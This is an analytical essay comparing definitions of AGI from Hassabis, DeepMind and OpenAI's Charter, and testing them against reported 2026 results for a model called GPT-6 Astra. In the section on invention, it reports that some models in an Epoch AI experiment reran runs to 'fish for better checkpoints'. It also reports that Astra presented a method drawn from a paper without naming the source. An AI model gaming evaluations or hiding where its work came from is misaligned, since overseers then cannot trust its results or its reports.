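Kantrowitz objected that many people would call a system superintelligent if it could do everything on Hassabis's list. "Of course not," Hassabis said, because individual humans have done these things. Einstein and Feynman came up with new theories, which is rare but possible with a human brain. He said superintelligence would have to go beyond what a human brain can do, such as by thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging weather satellites into one's brain.

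This works for each ability taken separately. But nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once, so Hassabis's AGI would have a wider range of abilities than any person who has lived, even if it never surpassed the best person in a given field. That would put it just below the top level of DeepMind's grid, which requires a system to outperform everyone. It would be much further below the superintelligence in DeepMind's later report. As AI寒武纪 explains, a superintelligence would have to outdo tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on almost any task. DeepMind's report also uses "AGI" for a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks, which Hassabis would not accept as AGI.

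So he can consistently distinguish the two terms, but the objection has more force in practice. According to the report, software can be copied exactly and can read several books in seconds. Anyone who had one system as inventive as Einstein could soon have thousands, and the period between Hassabis's AGI and superintelligence might be short. A government that waited until a system met his standard before preparing for AGI would probably start too late.

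### Whether language models were already general

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks Hassabis's threshold is in the wrong place. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general even though they could barely form a coherent sentence.

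Agüera y Arcas argues that a model needs grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word in a text well, so training on this one narrow task produces a broad ability. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. He says that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask them to do. Human brains do separate the two, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Language models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

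Much of this dispute is about the word "AGI". Hassabis could accept everything about the "Emerging AGI" rating that Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023 except its name. But there is also a substantive disagreement about learning. A model with fixed settings can attempt any task without being able to become good at it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a related point in Musser, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet and would learn better than we do from much less reading. If generality means the ability to learn, as Hassabis says, early language models had only a limited form of it.

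Agüera y Arcas has since questioned whether AGI has to be a single mind. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose that it may arrive through societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. That fits awkwardly with Hassabis's comparison to the brain, though perhaps less awkwardly than it seems, because the telescopes and jets he credits to the brain were the work of many brains over many generations.

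### His changing forecasts

Hassabis's predictions have moved a good deal in under two years. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), another Chinese report, traces the last three in this table.

| Date of forecast | Time until AGI | Approximate arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
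| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October 2026. His forecast did move nearer during 2026, but only back into the range he gave in January 2025, after lengthening in between. The physical skill he had just added to his definition may partly explain the January 2026 figure, but it can't explain the same figure in September 2025. He also doesn't seem to have lowered his standard to reach the shorter forecast. He still requires consistent thinking and original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the October interview.

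An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, argues that even the early forecasts allowed too little time to develop the capabilities Hassabis lists as missing. Continual learning, hierarchical planning and the rest are decades-old research problems. The essay says that most of the money goes into enlarging existing kinds of model, and that Hassabis doesn't seem sure his list is complete. It recommends forecasting each capability separately, which would probably lead most people to expect AGI later.

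For example, suppose five capabilities are missing and each has an 80% chance of arriving within three years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five in that time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one discovery would supply them all, the chance stays at 80%. Hassabis seems to have something like the second case in mind, since he told Kantrowitz that "one or two more big breakthroughs" might be enough, and he doesn't rule out that larger versions of existing models will suffice. But at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he still named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as missing, as Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reported.

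Eight months later he had cut his forecast to two to three years. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Isomorphic said its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. That is impressive, but progress in one field counts for little under Hassabis's definition. A system that kept learning after its training would be much better evidence for the shorter forecast.

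## How the definitions judge the same system

Testers score a hypothetical system on ten abilities, comparing it each time with adults who have that skill. It reaches the 99th percentile in four, the 60th in another four, and the 10th in the last two.

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. This system is a Competent AGI by that rule, because it passes the 50th percentile in eight of ten abilities. It would drop to Emerging if "most" meant more than eight in ten.

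To apply OpenAI's Charter definition, we would need to know how much paid work requires the two weak abilities. Suppose that paid work draws on all ten abilities equally. If each task needs just one ability, the system can do 80% of tasks without using a weak one. If each task needs two, picked at random, the share falls to 62%, and with three it falls to 47%, which is less than half. So the system could pass or fail depending on how many abilities an ordinary task combines, and most real jobs combine several. The result also depends on whether the 60th percentile is good enough to "outperform humans". If the system has to beat nearly everyone in the trade, only its four strongest abilities count, and it fails even when each task needs just one ability.

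The system is not AGI by Hassabis's definition, because he requires consistency, which rules out weak spots like these. Now suppose the developers raise the two weak abilities to the 60th percentile.

| Definition | Two abilities at the 10th percentile | The same two at the 60th |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of AGI | Competent | Competent |
| Charter definition | Depends on how much paid work needs the weak abilities | Yes, if it works autonomously and the 60th percentile is enough |
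| Hassabis | No, because it is inconsistent | No, because it lacks invention of the highest order |

The change would matter a great deal to the system's users but wouldn't affect its rating on the grid. Hassabis would still say no, because someone at the 99th percentile is one in a hundred, and Einstein was much rarer.

People could accept all these scores and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. They would disagree about which abilities count, particularly invention and physical skill, whether one weakness disqualifies a system that is strong elsewhere, and which humans set the standard. They would also disagree about whether AGI is a single threshold, as Hassabis and the Charter define it, or a scale, as Morris and colleagues do.

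### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman also expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He told the newsletter Stratechery in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

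On a podcast, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", which is close to what Hassabis had warned it might become. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits from enthusiasm about AI. 程 also quotes a podcast on which Huang said that AGI was already here, but that there was no chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia. Huang's standard therefore seems well below the top of OpenAI's five-level scheme, where AI does the work of an organization.

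In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim about the start of an era. The smartphone era, for example, began with phones that lacked most of today's features. That is a fair reading, but nobody can check the claim yet, because it depends on how people will look back on 2026.

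Shane Legg replied in the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, but he thought it did not. The report gives that definition as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. This is easier to meet than the Charter's definition because it leaves out physical jobs and doesn't require the system to outperform humans. Legg works for a competitor, but he was applying OpenAI's standard, which is less strict than his own.

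Hassabis does not seem to have answered Brockman directly. In October he still put AGI two to three years away, so he evidently did not think Astra was AGI.

Hassabis and OpenAI could both see all the scores of the invented system above and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Such disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived. The commentator in 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that it does, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would end the argument.

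### Paid work

The Charter definition is about work, and OpenAI's launch announcement provides some of the evidence. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, compared with 53.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, listed under professional work, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so neither result shows whether Astra outperforms people. The launch figures also need some caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI changed five of them after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

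The Remote Labor Index is closer to what the Charter describes. Its testers give AI systems whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The July rate is still far below the "most" in the Charter's definition, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it two months before Astra came out, so it is only indirect evidence about Astra.

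OpenAI has also measured how well agents do its own researchers' work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of task, which shows jagged intelligence within a single occupation. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, which runs a model once it is trained. These figures describe OpenAI's agents in general, not Astra alone. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep the least suitable ones, so the success rate across all their work may well be lower.

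The "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition is also a problem. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Few employers would accept an 80% success rate from an accountant, yet according to 虎嗅网, GPT-6 can work independently for only 70 minutes at that rate, compared with 12 hours at a 50% success rate.

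虎嗅网 also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. The article does not identify the model as Astra, but the loss is a poor result by Suleyman's money-making test.

On this evidence, Astra does not meet the Charter definition. The best counterargument is that "outperform" could include speed. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. If speed counts, Astra already outperforms people at many tasks it can finish reliably, but not at jobs where it fails half the time and a person gets them right. It may not always be cheaper, since the heaviest users among AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen.

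### Unfamiliar situations

Brockman's main evidence came from a test called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

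Scores on the test rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

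ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the adapted score seems more relevant for judging what a system can do, because human players don't have to forget their reasoning between moves, and OpenAI says the changes were not specific to this test.

Keeping what it had already worked out apparently helped Astra more than reasoning harder did. It scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard setup at maximum effort.

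Astra also learned efficiently. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines at this kind of learning. The baseline comes from ordinary volunteers, not experts, so the result would impress someone who wants AGI to match a typical person more than someone who wants it to match Einstein.

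ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Hassabis proposes this kind of search for flaws.

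Other companies have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% and a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%, without specifying the setup. If a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, Google would have had it in October. That month, its parent company's chief scientist said AGI was still years away.

Learning a game's rules while playing is also different from continual learning. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves in these games, but 虎嗅网 points out that it discards the notation afterwards, so it cannot build on it in later tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search through earlier work. This should help with long projects, but it leaves the model itself unchanged, so it isn't what Hassabis means by learning.

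In July, the research group Epoch AI introduced a more direct test, EBR-bench, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and Epoch AI concluded that they struggle to. The models it tested were older than Astra.

### Invention

AI systems proved important mathematical results in 2026, and Astra deserves credit for some of them. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI announced at the launch that Astra had helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. One term in that bound had not changed for more than 80 years.

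The Navier–Stokes proof is more famous, but it is weaker evidence about Astra because a more capable internal OpenAI model produced it, and Astra then formalized and verified it. AGI Society rightly objects to crediting one system with the achievements of several, since a company may own ten excellent narrow programs without owning a general one.

None of these results would satisfy Hassabis, because people had already asked the questions. His distinction between solving a problem and posing one is not sharp. A hard proof may need new concepts, and general relativity answered a known problem, since other physicists were also trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity. But Einstein had to decide what a good answer would look like, whereas a mathematician trying to narrow the gap between primes knows exactly what would count as success. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also sees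 invention as the main ability AI still lacks, according to Bauschard, and the next ARC-AGI test will focus on it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that resembles a miniature Einstein test. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

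On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. After Owen and Bye adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%, which Sol seems to have achieved by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

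Astra did better, but it had probably read the SDPO paper during training. It searched the code it was given for "SDPO", then presented its method without mentioning the source. It still didn't fully match the original. Its score is therefore some evidence of how well it can carry out an idea, but almost no evidence of whether it can come up with one.

The experiment used only one target invention, SDPO, which many human researchers would probably also have failed to come up with. Their likely failure matters for a definition based on typical people, but not for Hassabis's. Sol and Fable 5 fell well short of inventing SDPO, which is a far smaller discovery than relativity. No comparable test of Astra's inventiveness exists yet.

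### Physical skill and the DeepMind grid

OpenAI's launch results for Astra include nothing on robotics. AGI Society lists several older proposals for testing physical ability, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. It also cites Waymo's comparisons of crash rates for its driverless cars and human drivers, but those cars are a separate, narrow system, so their safety record is not evidence of what Astra can do. If AGI requires the "physical intelligence" that Hassabis mentioned at Davos, there is no evidence that Astra has it. That lack of evidence would also count against Astra under a literal reading of the Charter.

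"Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, so its grid is the most favourable of the three standards for Astra. Astra is still hard to place on the grid, because most benchmarks give a percentage of correct answers rather than a percentile among skilled adults. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which is almost certainly far above what the median mathematician could manage. On short desk tasks with clear answers, Astra is probably at least Competent. On projects that last for days, its reliability figures suggest it often performs worse than a typical professional. Whether it is a Competent AGI overall depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

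Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a test he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had chosen ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Like DeepMind's "most", this test lets a system fail some tasks, but it specifies the tasks and the pass mark in advance.

If Astra isn't Competent, it is still an Emerging AGI, the rating that Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023. On their scale, the "AGI era" to which Brockman welcomed reporters had begun at least three years earlier.
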